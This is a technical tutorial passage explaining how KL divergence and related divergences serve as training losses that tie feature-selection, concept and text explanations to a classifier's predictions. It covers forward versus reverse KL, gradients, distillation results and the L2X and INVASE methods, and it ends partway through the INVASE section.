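# KL divergence as a training loss that ties explanations to model predictions

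## What is being compared: predictions, explanations and KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and it is now widely used in machine learning as a training loss, a number to be minimised during training. Some researchers in explainable machine learning use it to tie an explanation to the model it explains. They compare the model's prediction from the full input with a second prediction from the explanation alone, and penalise the KL divergence between the two. This term is called an alignment loss because training pulls the two distributions together, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.

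### Predictions and explanations

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural classifiers return a probability for each class as well as the most probable label. For a film review, the output might be 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". These probabilities sum to one and form the model's predictive distribution, written p. The distribution contains more information than the label, since (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) both give the label "positive".

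A large network reaches p through far too many operations for anyone to follow, so researchers attach explanations to it. The main forms are these:

- An attribution map gives every input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for how much it mattered.
- A selection keeps a few features and drops the rest. The network that does the choosing is the selector. On a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, the selection is a subgraph.
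- Concepts are recurring patterns inside the network, such as stripes or wheels, which researchers represent as directions in its internal activations.
- A text explanation is a sentence or paragraph in ordinary language, often from a language model.

The first two kinds of explanation overlap, because keeping only the highest-scoring features turns a map into a selection. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods of these two kinds all work by removing features and observing how the model's behavior changes.

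### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two criteria that earlier work often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce text that reads well, but nothing in its training connects that text to what the classifier computed. They suspect that the worst combination is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

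They also want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will do better with this system, although the highlighted text had no bearing on any prediction.

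An experiment gives the worry some support. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors invented explanations of image classifiers and asked whether they would recommend each model. Every explanation came with a faithfulness score, either very low or very high, and highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image. Doctors reading chest X-rays went by whether the highlighted region fitted what they already knew. So did students whom the researchers had just taught to tell male from female monarch butterflies. Laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, though not all of those results reached statistical significance. The samples are small, and users in ordinary life have no such score on the screen. (The study's word for agreement with prior knowledge is "alignment", a third sense of the term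 and one close to plausibility.)

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls faithfulness an "incompletely specified" relation between model and explanation, and compares three established measures of it. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when only the selected words remain, so a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected words are removed, so a larger drop is better. Infidelity applies to attribution scores and measures their error in predicting how the output changes under perturbation. Any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

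Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ sharply when an input is redundant. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone is enough to produce the prediction. Keeping only "superb" preserves the probability, and so does deleting only "superb", so selecting that word scores perfectly on sufficiency and zero on comprehensiveness. A loss that compares p with a prediction from the explanation alone measures sufficiency, so it would give the selector no incentive to include "excellent".

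Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and argue for treating it as a matter of degree. A divergence provides a graded measure of how closely two predictions agree on the inputs tested. Much of the dispute among researchers is about whether that agreement amounts to faithfulness.

### The divergence itself

For two distributions p and q over the same classes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ],

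where the sum runs over the classes y. The easiest reading goes through surprise. If someone gives an outcome probability q(y) and it happens, their surprise is −ln q(y): zero for a certainty, and larger the less likely they thought it. When outcomes really follow p, a person who believes q suffers more surprise on average than a person who believes p. KL(p‖q) is that expected extra surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

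Take p = (0.9, 0.1) for the film review and q = (0.5, 0.5), as if the explanation had left the second prediction at even odds. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Calculating the difference in surprise gives the same result. The believer in q has a surprise of 0.693 nats whatever happens, the believer in p has an average surprise of 0.325 nats, and the difference is 0.368 nats. A single class can contribute a negative amount, as the second does here, but the total is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

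KL depends on the order of p and q, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Swapping them in the example gives 0.511. Anyone designing a loss therefore has to choose between forward KL, KL(p‖q), and reverse KL, KL(q‖p). KL also has no upper bound. If the model is certain of its answer and q gives that class a probability of 0.01, forward KL is 4.6 nats. At 0.0001, it is 9.2 nats, double the penalty, even though in a two-class problem q predicts the same wrong label both times.

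*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a KL-based measure of whether a language model relies on shortcuts instead of its written reasoning. After reinforcement learning had made the model's answers nearly deterministic, this measure depended strongly and erratically on how peaked the answer distribution was, while a gradient-based measure varied more smoothly. The paper keeps KL as a secondary diagnostic in such cases. A large KL between two very confident predictions is therefore weak evidence of how much they disagree, and comparing KL values between an uncertain model and a confident one requires care.

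### From an explanation to a distribution over classes

An explanation such as "the word *moving* mattered" must be converted into class probabilities before KL divergence can compare it with a prediction. The usual method is to hide the rest of the input and predict again. The second prediction is the explanation-based distribution, written q, and the network that makes it is the evaluator, which can be the original classifier or a separate network. If the classifier gives (0.9, 0.1) for the whole review and the evaluator gives (0.8, 0.2) for the selected word, forward KL is 0.037 nats, a tenth of what it would be if the evaluator gave (0.5, 0.5).

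Hiding is the awkward step, because most classifiers need a value in every input slot. Covert and colleagues catalogue the ways round this. Some methods put zeros or a default such as grey pixels in the hidden slots. Others blur the hidden region, or fill it with samples from a generative model. Blurring leaves traces: a mountain is still visible after a blur, so the evaluator can still use what the explanation supposedly left out. Covert and colleagues argue that only one approach fits the axioms of probability, namely averaging the model's output over the values that the hidden features could take given the visible ones:

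F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where f is the classifier, S the set of visible features and x_S their values. Computing this average exactly is expensive. Two feature-selection methods, L2X and REAL-X, approximate it by training a second network to match the classifier's predictions when groups of features are missing. They then score a selection by the loss between F(x_S) and the full output F(x), which is output comparison in its plainest form.

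The choice of filler can change how good an explanation appears. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) removed the highest-scoring pixels from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Accuracy fell differently depending on whether they filled the gaps with black, which carries no information in these images, or with the mean pixel value. The network saw no images with grey patches in training, so the patches themselves may cause part of the change in its output. Ismail et al. conclude that such tests can be unreliable unless one knows what an uninformative filler looks like. This caution also applies to q, which depends partly on the filler.

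Explanations made of concepts or text need another way to produce the second distribution. A concept method can rebuild the network's internal activations from the concepts alone and run the remaining layers on the result. *FACE* (2025), a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, does this. However, a good prediction from concepts does not show that the concepts mean what their labels suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies classifiers that route their predictions through named concepts added after training, and reports that accuracy on the final task is deceptive. It compares the learned concept directions with ground-truth directions and finds that the concepts become less faithful as the data used to learn them differs more from the task data.

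When an explanation is text, a human or machine reader has to turn it into a prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), an observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a nearby question. A faithful explanation should make that prediction more accurate. This test is more demanding than comparing p with q on a single input, because the explanation has to help with a question it was not written for.

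### Attribution maps are distributions of another kind

Dividing the absolute values in an attribution map by their sum also gives a probability distribution. KL divergence can then compare the map with another map, but not with the model's prediction. The formula pairs terms one by one, and the entries of a map don't correspond to those of a prediction. For a 28-by-28 image of a digit, the map has 784 entries, one per pixel, while the prediction has ten, one per class.

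Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) use KL divergence to compare relevance maps in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*. Their method, KMEx, converts a trained image classifier into one that explains itself. It keeps the encoder, which turns an image into a vector, finds a few typical points (prototypes) for each class by clustering, and assigns each new image to the class of its nearest prototype. To test whether the converted model still responds to the same pixels as the original, they compute a relevance map for each model, normalise both maps, and take the KL divergence between them. Over 100 MNIST test images, the average divergence was 0.130 for KMEx and 0.656 to 0.749 for three rival self-explaining models. They note that the low figure is unsurprising because KMEx reuses the original encoder. All four models classify MNIST with between 99.2 and 99.4 per cent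 accuracy, so accuracy does not show how far their maps differ. KMEx uses the divergence only for evaluation, not as a training loss.

Output comparison and map comparison can even appear in one loss with opposite signs. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, studied attention weights, which some networks compute internally to decide how much each word counts and which researchers often read as an attribution map. They trained a second model to copy a first model's predictions while moving its attention away:

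loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a‖α_b).

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the new and the original model, α_a and α_b are their attention maps, and TVD (total variation distance) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. On IMDb film reviews, the predictions differed by a TVD of only 0.014 on average. The attention maps differed by 0.405 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.693. Similar predictions therefore do not guarantee similar attention maps. The losses that tie explanations to predictions compare outputs, so p and q are distributions over classes.

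### The general objective and its three choices

Nearly all such losses have the same outline:

total loss = R + λ · D(p, q).

D is a divergence, usually KL. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters relative to the other term, R. This term may be the ordinary classification loss, a sparsity penalty that grows with each feature shown, or the error in reconstructing the network's activations.

R is included because p and q can agree without the explanation being useful. If a selector shows the entire input and the evaluator is the classifier itself, then q equals p and the divergence is zero, but we learn nothing about the prediction. If training can change the classifier, the divergence can also reach zero when the classifier returns the same probabilities for every input. A sparsity penalty rules out the first solution, and a classification loss rules out the second.

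Within this outline a designer has three things to settle.

1. The direction of the divergence. The distribution that comes first supplies the weights in the sum, and so determines which errors cost most.
2. The side that training changes. With a fixed model, p is a constant target and only the explainer or evaluator learns. Ismail and colleagues instead train the classifier: p comes from the full input, q comes from the same network with the low-gradient features masked, and the classifier's parameters affect both. A designer can also apply a stop-gradient, which treats one side of the loss as a constant so that only the other side moves.
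3. The place where the explanation enters. It can be a mask on the input, a reconstruction of internal activations, as in *FACE*, or a text that another model reads.

Some researchers argue that an explanation should be trained to reproduce the model's output probabilities, because an explanation that does so has kept the information the prediction needed. Others would train the model itself to agree with its explanation, so that it depends on the input in a simpler way that the explanation can describe. Sceptics reply that matching outputs cannot establish faithfulness without further constraints, because the choice of features alone may reveal the answer (leakage) and two models may compute the same probabilities in different ways.

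## What the direction of the divergence changes

In forward KL, KL(p‖q), each class contributes p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)], which is large when the model gives a class high probability and the explanation-based distribution gives it little. In reverse KL, KL(q‖p), each class contributes q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)], which is large when the explanation leads the evaluator to favour a class that the model gives almost no probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, describes what happens when q gives a class zero probability. Forward KL is infinite if p gives that class any probability, while in reverse KL the class contributes zero, however probable it is under p.

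Suppose a classifier hesitates between two classes and has nearly excluded a third, so that p = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). From explanation A the evaluator predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which commits to one of the two likely classes. From explanation B it predicts (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is no better than knowing nothing. The contributions in nats, rounded, are these:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Total |
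|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, A | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Forward KL, B | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL, A | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL, B | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

Forward KL ranks explanation B ahead of A, and reverse KL does the opposite. Nearly all of A's forward penalty comes from the second class, to which the model gave the same probability as the first and the evaluator gave almost none. B's reverse penalty comes from the third class, to which the evaluator gave a probability of one third and the model one fiftieth. Neither ranking is plainly wrong, because A doesn't show that the model found the first two classes equally likely, and B doesn't show that it found the third very unlikely.

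### The gradients

A loss acts on a network through its gradient, so a large penalty matters only if it produces a large correction. The evaluator computes a raw score z_i for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

It follows that the derivative of ln q_j with respect to z_i is 1 − q_i when i = j, and −q_i otherwise. In forward KL only the part −Σ_j p_j ln q_j depends on the logits, so

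∂KL(p‖q)/∂z_i = −p_i + q_i Σ_j p_j = q_i − p_i.

For reverse KL the weights change too. The derivative of q_j is q_j(1 − q_i) when i = j and −q_j q_i otherwise. Multiplying each by ln(q_j/p_j) + 1 and adding up gives

∂KL(q‖p)/∂z_i = q_i [ ln(q_i/p_i) − KL(q‖p) ].

The "+1" drops out because probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero.

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit. For the second class under explanation A, the gradient is −0.44 with forward KL and −0.14 with reverse KL. If the evaluator assigns almost no probability to that class, with q = (0.949, 0.001, 0.050), the forward gradient becomes −0.49 and the reverse gradient shrinks to −0.007, although the error is worse. The reverse gradient shrinks because the bracket is multiplied by q_i. The logarithm inside the bracket grows in magnitude as q_i falls, but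 much more slowly than q_i shrinks, so the product goes to zero. An evaluator that starts out nearly excluding a class it shouldn't can therefore take a long time to recover under reverse KL.

At the other extreme, where p_i is close to zero and q_i is not, reverse KL gives the larger corrections. The forward gradient always lies between −1 and 1, even when the loss is very large, but the reverse gradient has no such limit. In a two-class problem where the evaluator gives even odds and the model gives one class a probability of one in a million, the forward gradient on that class is 0.5 and the reverse gradient is about 3.5. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) concludes that a plain weighted sum of the two losses is hard to control, because the reverse term can dominate the forward term whatever the weights.

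### The entropy term, and what happens when p can move

Forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(p‖q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y) + Σ p(y) ln p(y) = H(p, q) − H(p).

The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the average surprise of someone who believes q, and the entropy H(p) is the average surprise of someone who believes p. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. In the example, H(p) is 0.78 nats, so A's divergence is 1.58 − 0.78 = 0.80 nats and B's is 1.10 − 0.78 = 0.32 nats.

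When the model is fixed, H(p) is constant and has no gradient, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising forward KL. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies how small language models learn from large ones, therefore drops H(p) from the forward loss.

Cross-entropy and KL(p‖q) have different minima once training can change p. Cross-entropy averages the values −ln q(y) with weights p(y), so it is smallest when p puts all its weight on the class with the highest q(y). *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning, states this as an inequality. If q = (0.6, 0.4), the cross-entropy is 0.67 when p = q but only 0.51 when p = (1, 0). Leaving out H(p) as if it were a constant therefore trains the model to be certain of whichever class its explanation favours, even slightly. The term −H(p) rewards the model for spreading its probability and moves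 the minimum back to p = q.

Explanation B gives a flat q, so the cross-entropy is ln 3 whatever the model predicts, and only the −H(p) term affects training. Minimizing that term moves p towards equal probabilities. The full forward KL therefore makes a trainable model less certain on inputs whose explanations are uninformative, to the extent that the ordinary classification loss allows.

The gradients also swap forms when the loss updates the model instead of the explanation. The gradient of forward KL with respect to the model's logits is p_i [ln(p_i/q_i) − KL(p‖q)], which is the reverse KL formula with p and q exchanged. A classifier that gives a class almost no probability therefore gets almost no correction from forward KL, even if the explanation points strongly to that class. How training behaves depends on whether the loss updates the model or the explanation, as well as on the direction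 of the divergence.

### Three alternatives

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Squared error on logits compares the raw scores before the softmax. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the figures below use logits with each set's mean subtracted.

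| Measure | A | B | Symmetric | Largest value | When one distribution gives a class zero and the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.80 | 0.32 | no | none | infinite if the zero is in q |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.68 | no | none | infinite if the zero is in p |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.14 | 0.10 | yes | 0.693 | finite |
| Total variation | 0.44 | 0.31 | yes | 1 | finite |
| Squared logit error | 6.23 | 6.82 | yes | none | infinite |

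*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes Jensen–Shannon as, in principle, a more stable compromise between the two KL directions. Its ceiling keeps a single confident error from dominating a batch of training examples, but a bounded loss can still have the weakness of reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon gradient with respect to the evaluator's logits is ½ q_i [ln(q_i/m_i) − KL(q‖m)], which has the same factor q_i as the reverse KL gradient. In the case above, where the evaluator gave the second class a probability of 0.001, the gradient for that class is −0.003. The gradient of total variation also has this factor and is −0.001, so either loss would do little to raise the class's probability.

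A weighted version of Jensen–Shannon mixes p and q unequally and, after rescaling, approaches forward KL at one end of the weight's range and reverse KL at the other. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, tried the whole range on a small artificial language model. Early in training, the entropy of the trained distribution fell smoothly as the weight moved towards the reverse end. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at one particular weight, so a small change in the weight can have a large effect near that point and almost none elsewhere.

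Total variation is the easiest of these to interpret, since it bounds how far any class's probability can be off. Pinsker's inequality limits it to at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees that no class's probability differs by more than 0.1. This bound holds for both forward and reverse KL because total variation is symmetric, although *TMPO* presents it as an advantage of forward KL.

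Squared logit error counts every class equally, however improbable. Two thirds of B's error in the table comes from the class to which the model gives 2 per cent, which is why the measure slightly favours A. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, related squared logit error to KL through the temperature τ, which divides all logits before the softmax and flattens the distributions as it rises. They showed that training with KL approaches matching the logits as τ grows and matching the top label as τ goes to zero. In their experiments squared logit error gave better students than KL, though KL with a small τ worked better when the training data contained wrong labels. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, extended the result to both directions.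 They showed that direction no longer matters at high temperature, because the forward and reverse gradients both tend to the difference between the logits, divided by τ² and the number of classes.

### Covering modes and seeking them

People often call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. The usual example is fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over all the peaks, while minimising reverse KL concentrates it on one.

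*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when a mixture's components do not overlap and the approximation can consist of only one of them, reverse KL is lowest for the component with the largest weight. On component j, the mixture's density is the weight π_j times the component's own density, so the reverse KL is −ln π_j. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three possible approximations have reverse KLs of 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. Reverse KL adds no separate penalty for the half of the mixture that the best approximation misses, while forward KL would be infinite for all three. In practice the result can be worse than the theorem suggests, since gradient descent on reverse KL may settle on one of the smaller peaks, as *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) points out.

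These differences arise only when q is restricted to a narrower set of distributions, as *Distilling Policy Distillation* notes. Over all distributions, both directions have the same minimum, q = p. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, use this to object to the slogan. A language model's output is a softmax over a finite vocabulary, which can take any shape, with any number of peaks. Setting the forward gradient to zero for every word gives q = p directly. Setting the reverse gradient to zero makes ln(q_i/p_i) the same for every word, and since both distributions sum to one, this also forces q = p. In their toy examples, both losses reached the target distribution within 200 passes over the data, whatever its shape.

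The objection also applies to an evaluator that predicts one of ten classes, because its output is also a softmax. But the evaluator is limited in another way, because it receives only the explanation. Different inputs can produce the same explanation, and the evaluator must then give the same prediction for all of them. Under forward KL, the best prediction is the ordinary average of the model's predictions for those inputs, which is what Covert and colleagues argued for. Under reverse KL, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

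For explanations that leave information out, it is safer to describe reverse KL as treating zero probabilities as vetoes than as seeking modes. Suppose a selector shows the same word for two equally common reviews, and the model's predictions for them are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.40, 0.60). The best single prediction from that word is (0.695, 0.305) under forward KL and (0.890, 0.110) under reverse KL. The reverse answer is more confident because it is a normalized geometric mean, in which one near-zero probability sharply lowers the result for that class. This example fits the mode-seeking description, but a case with three classes and predictions of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) does not. There, reverse KL gives (0.476, 0.476, 0.048), which favors neither peak and is flatter than the forward answer of (0.495, 0.495, 0.010).

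Direction also matters little once q is close to p. Zucchet and Linderman show that when q_i/p_i is near one, ln(q_i/p_i) is approximately 1 − p_i/q_i, and substituting this into the reverse gradient gives q_i − p_i. The ratio must be near one for every class. A small KL does not ensure that, because q_i can be wrong by a factor of a hundred for an improbable class and barely affect the total.

### Evidence from distillation

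Most of the experimental evidence on direction comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". Here p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. For language models, each class is a possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

Wu and colleagues distilled two teacher-student pairs on about 14,000 instructions with responses, then scored the students on three test sets by ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. Reverse KL scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by between 0.08 and 1.7 points, and forward KL scored higher in the sixth by 0.8. They call the gap minor and attribute it to the order in which each loss fits parts of the distribution. In their toy runs, forward KL fitted the head (the probable tokens) first, while reverse KL started with the tail. Their method, AKL, weights the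 two losses by whether the student is further off in the head or the tail, and it scored higher than both in all six comparisons.

Luong and colleagues replied that short training only partly accounts for the difference. Real students lack the capacity to match a teacher over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and reverse KL helps by letting them ignore most of it. In their toy experiment with 1,000 classes, the two directions reached similar solutions after 300 passes, but with 50,000 classes reverse KL was clearly ahead. Training explanations for an image classifier with ten classes should therefore gain little from this effect.

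The two papers could both be right about the tail, although in one reverse KL fits it first and in the other reverse KL neglects it. Jung, Yoon and colleagues analyzed the gradients in *ToDi* and found that forward KL mainly raises the probabilities of tokens the student underestimates, while reverse KL mainly lowers those it overestimates. A student that begins with too much probability in the tail will lose the excess quickly under reverse KL. Once those probabilities are small, the factor q_i leaves almost no signal for correcting their proportions.

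Luong and colleagues also found a cost. Students trained with reverse KL gave their predictions an average confidence of 0.91, against 0.75 with forward KL, and were more confident than the teacher. To explain this they single out one target class m and split the loss:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q̃‖p̃) + (1 − q_m) KL(q̂‖p̂).

Here q̃ and p̃ record only "class m or not", and q̂ and p̂ are the distributions over the remaining classes, rescaled to sum to one. The second term shrinks when the student matches the model's split among the other classes, but it also shrinks when q_m rises. In explanation A, the evaluator splits the other two classes evenly, while the model splits them 49 to 2. The divergence between those splits is 0.95 nats, but with q_m = 0.90 the second term is only 0.09. This effect requires at least three classes, so it would not occur in a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative.

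Temperature upsets the ranking of the two directions altogether. Luong and Chen observe that recent comparisons mostly leave τ at 1, where a confident teacher's distribution has little to teach beyond its top choice. They distilled GPT-2 and OPT models with τ at 1 and again with a tuned τ, and averaged ROUGE-L over three test sets:

| Student | Forward KL, τ = 1 | Forward KL, tuned τ | Reverse KL, τ = 1 | Reverse KL, tuned τ |
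|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.70 | 25.53 | 23.21 | 23.70 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 25.00 | 29.08 | 25.17 | 28.63 |

Forward KL goes from behind to ahead in both cases, though only narrowly for OPT. The same experiments raise doubt about the earlier ones, because AKL, the best method in Wu and colleagues' tests, came last of all the losses on GPT-2 at τ = 1, with 18.43. If details of the set-up can move a method from first to last, a one-point lead is weak evidence that either direction is better.

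The comparison also depends on the evaluation metric. *Distillation Scaling Laws* recommends forward KL, and reports that a student with 546 million parameters reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 on the data with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. But cross-entropy on data is itself a forward measure. It heavily penalises a student for giving little probability to what occurs, which gives a student trained on forward KL an advantage.

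The effect on certainty is more consistent than the effect on quality. Zucchet and Linderman prove that when forward KL training has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining KL. The proof requires only a softmax output whose logits training can scale up or down, so it should also hold for an evaluator. The evaluator would then be less certain than the model on average, with its entropy higher by exactly the remaining KL. Explanation B happens to satisfy the equation on its own, with an entropy of 1.10 against the model's 0.78 and a forward KL of 0.32. Reverse KL has no such identity. In their toy model, it usually lowered the student's entropy but raised it when the task became too hard for the student. When they distilled Qwen3 models into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every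 teacher they tried.

One of their experiments, on self-distillation, resembles a model learning from its own explanation. The teacher and student are the same network, but the teacher has extra information in its input, much as p comes from the full input and q from part of it. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, reverse KL made the entropy collapse. The extra information made the teacher more certain, the loss made the student more certain still, and that certainty carried over to the next teacher. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the current student, but not when the teacher followed the student slowly. Each curve comes from a single training run. The gradient in these runs passed only through the student, so they do not show what happens when the loss also changes p directly.

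## The case for fitting explanations to a fixed model's predictions

When the model is fixed, an alignment loss falls only if the explanation or the evaluator improves. Researchers who train explanations this way start from the idea of sufficiency. An explanation is sufficient if the model would make the same prediction from it alone. For example, if the model predicts the same probabilities from ten words of a film review as from all 231, those ten words are sufficient.

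The criterion is practical because training leaves the model unchanged, so its accuracy can't suffer, and nobody has to write example explanations for the selector to imitate. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) follow Jacovi and Goldberg in arguing that human annotations would be the wrong target anyway.

"The same prediction" has to mean the same distribution, not just the same top class. Suppose a classifier reads a chest X-ray and gives pneumonia 0.60, tuberculosis 0.39 and no disease 0.01. From the explanation alone, the evaluator gives 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. A doctor would treat these two predictions very differently. A test that looks only at the top class would miss the difference, because pneumonia is still at 0.60, but the forward KL is 1.39 nats.

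### The information that a set of features keeps

KL has a further justification from information theory. Let X be a random input and let Y be a label drawn from the model's predictive distribution for X, so that p(Y|X) is the p of the earlier formulas. Choose a set of features S and keep it the same for every input. Then p(Y|X_S) is the average of the model's predictions over all inputs that share the visible values. The expected KL divergence between the two is

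E[ KL(p(Y|X)‖p(Y|X_S)) ] = E[ ln p(Y|X) − ln p(Y|X_S) ]

= E[ ln (p(Y|X)/p(Y)) ] − E[ ln (p(Y|X_S)/p(Y)) ]

= I(X;Y) − I(X_S;Y).

The second line subtracts and adds back ln p(Y), where p(Y) is the overall frequency of each label. I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, or how much knowing X reduces surprise at Y on average. I(X;Y) is constant for a fixed model, so the set S with the smallest expected KL also keeps the most information about the model's output.

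For example, two words each appear independently in half of a set of reviews. A model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if the first word is present and 0.1 if it isn't, and ignores the second word. The input carries 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information about the label. Keeping only the first word preserves all of this information, so the expected KL is zero. Keeping only the second word gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for every review, so the expected KL is 0.368 nats.

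The identity assumes that S does not depend on the input. If a selector picks different features for different inputs, the choice itself can carry information about the label, which p(Y|X_S) does not capture.

In practice an evaluator q has to stand in for p(Y|X_S), which adds a second term:

E[ KL(p(Y|X)‖q(Y|X_S)) ] = I(X;Y) − I(X_S;Y) + E[ KL(p(Y|X_S)‖q(Y|X_S)) ].

The extra term is the evaluator's error, which is never negative. For a fixed S, a low loss therefore shows that the features carry nearly all the information. A high loss is harder to interpret because either the features or the evaluator may be poor.

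### L2X: a fixed number of features

Three papers from 2018 to 2020 turned this idea into training methods. Their experiments are now dated and mostly used small networks and artificial data, but later methods still use the same components.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X. The user sets a number k, and the selector picks k features for each input to maximise I(X_S;Y). This is hard to do directly because the true p(Y|X_S) is unknown and there are too many subsets to try. For example, a 400-word review has about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ sets of ten words.

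For the first problem they use a variational bound, meaning that they replace the unknown distribution with a trainable one that can only underestimate the information. This is the evaluator q, a single network that receives the input with zeros in place of the hidden features. Selector and evaluator train together to maximise

E[ Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|x_S) ].

This is the cross-entropy with its sign changed, so for a fixed model maximising it minimises forward KL.

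The second problem is that choosing a subset is a discrete step with no gradient. L2X replaces it with a smooth approximation:

1. The selector gives every feature a weight.
2. Training adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight and applies a softmax at a temperature of 0.1. Nearly all the resulting mass falls on one feature, usually one with a high weight.
3. It repeats this k times and keeps each feature's largest value across the draws. The result is close to a mask of ones and zeros, with fewer than k ones if two draws hit the same feature.
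4. It multiplies the input by the mask and passes it to the evaluator, and the gradient flows back through all these steps to the selector.

After training, the selector runs without noise. It processes each input once, and the k features with the highest weights are the explanation. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, need thousands of queries to the model for each input.

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial datasets with ten features, where they knew which features determined the label. In one, the label depends on the product of two features, and neither feature alone helps predict it. L2X ranked the true features at least as well as LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods on all four datasets, and better than any of them on two. They then used L2X to explain three real classifiers. To check sufficiency, they fed the selected features back to the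 original classifier, with the others set to zero, and counted how often its label stayed the same. For the reviews, they also asked crowdworkers to infer the sentiment from the selected text.

| Classifier | What L2X kept | Classifier's label unchanged | Crowdworkers matched the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 1 sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |
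| Convolutional network, digits 3 and 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

The paper's text gives 84.4 per cent for the single sentence. These figures are good for such small selections, but they are less demanding than the training objective. They consider only the top label in two-class problems, where guessing would be right about half the time, and the results table includes no other method. The crowdworkers' score is closer to a measure of plausibility, since it depends on whether people find the same words informative.

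### INVASE: a price for each feature

A fixed k is awkward when some predictions depend on two features and others on five. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary and charge for each feature instead. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the loss as

E[ KL(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|x_S)) + λ·|S| ],

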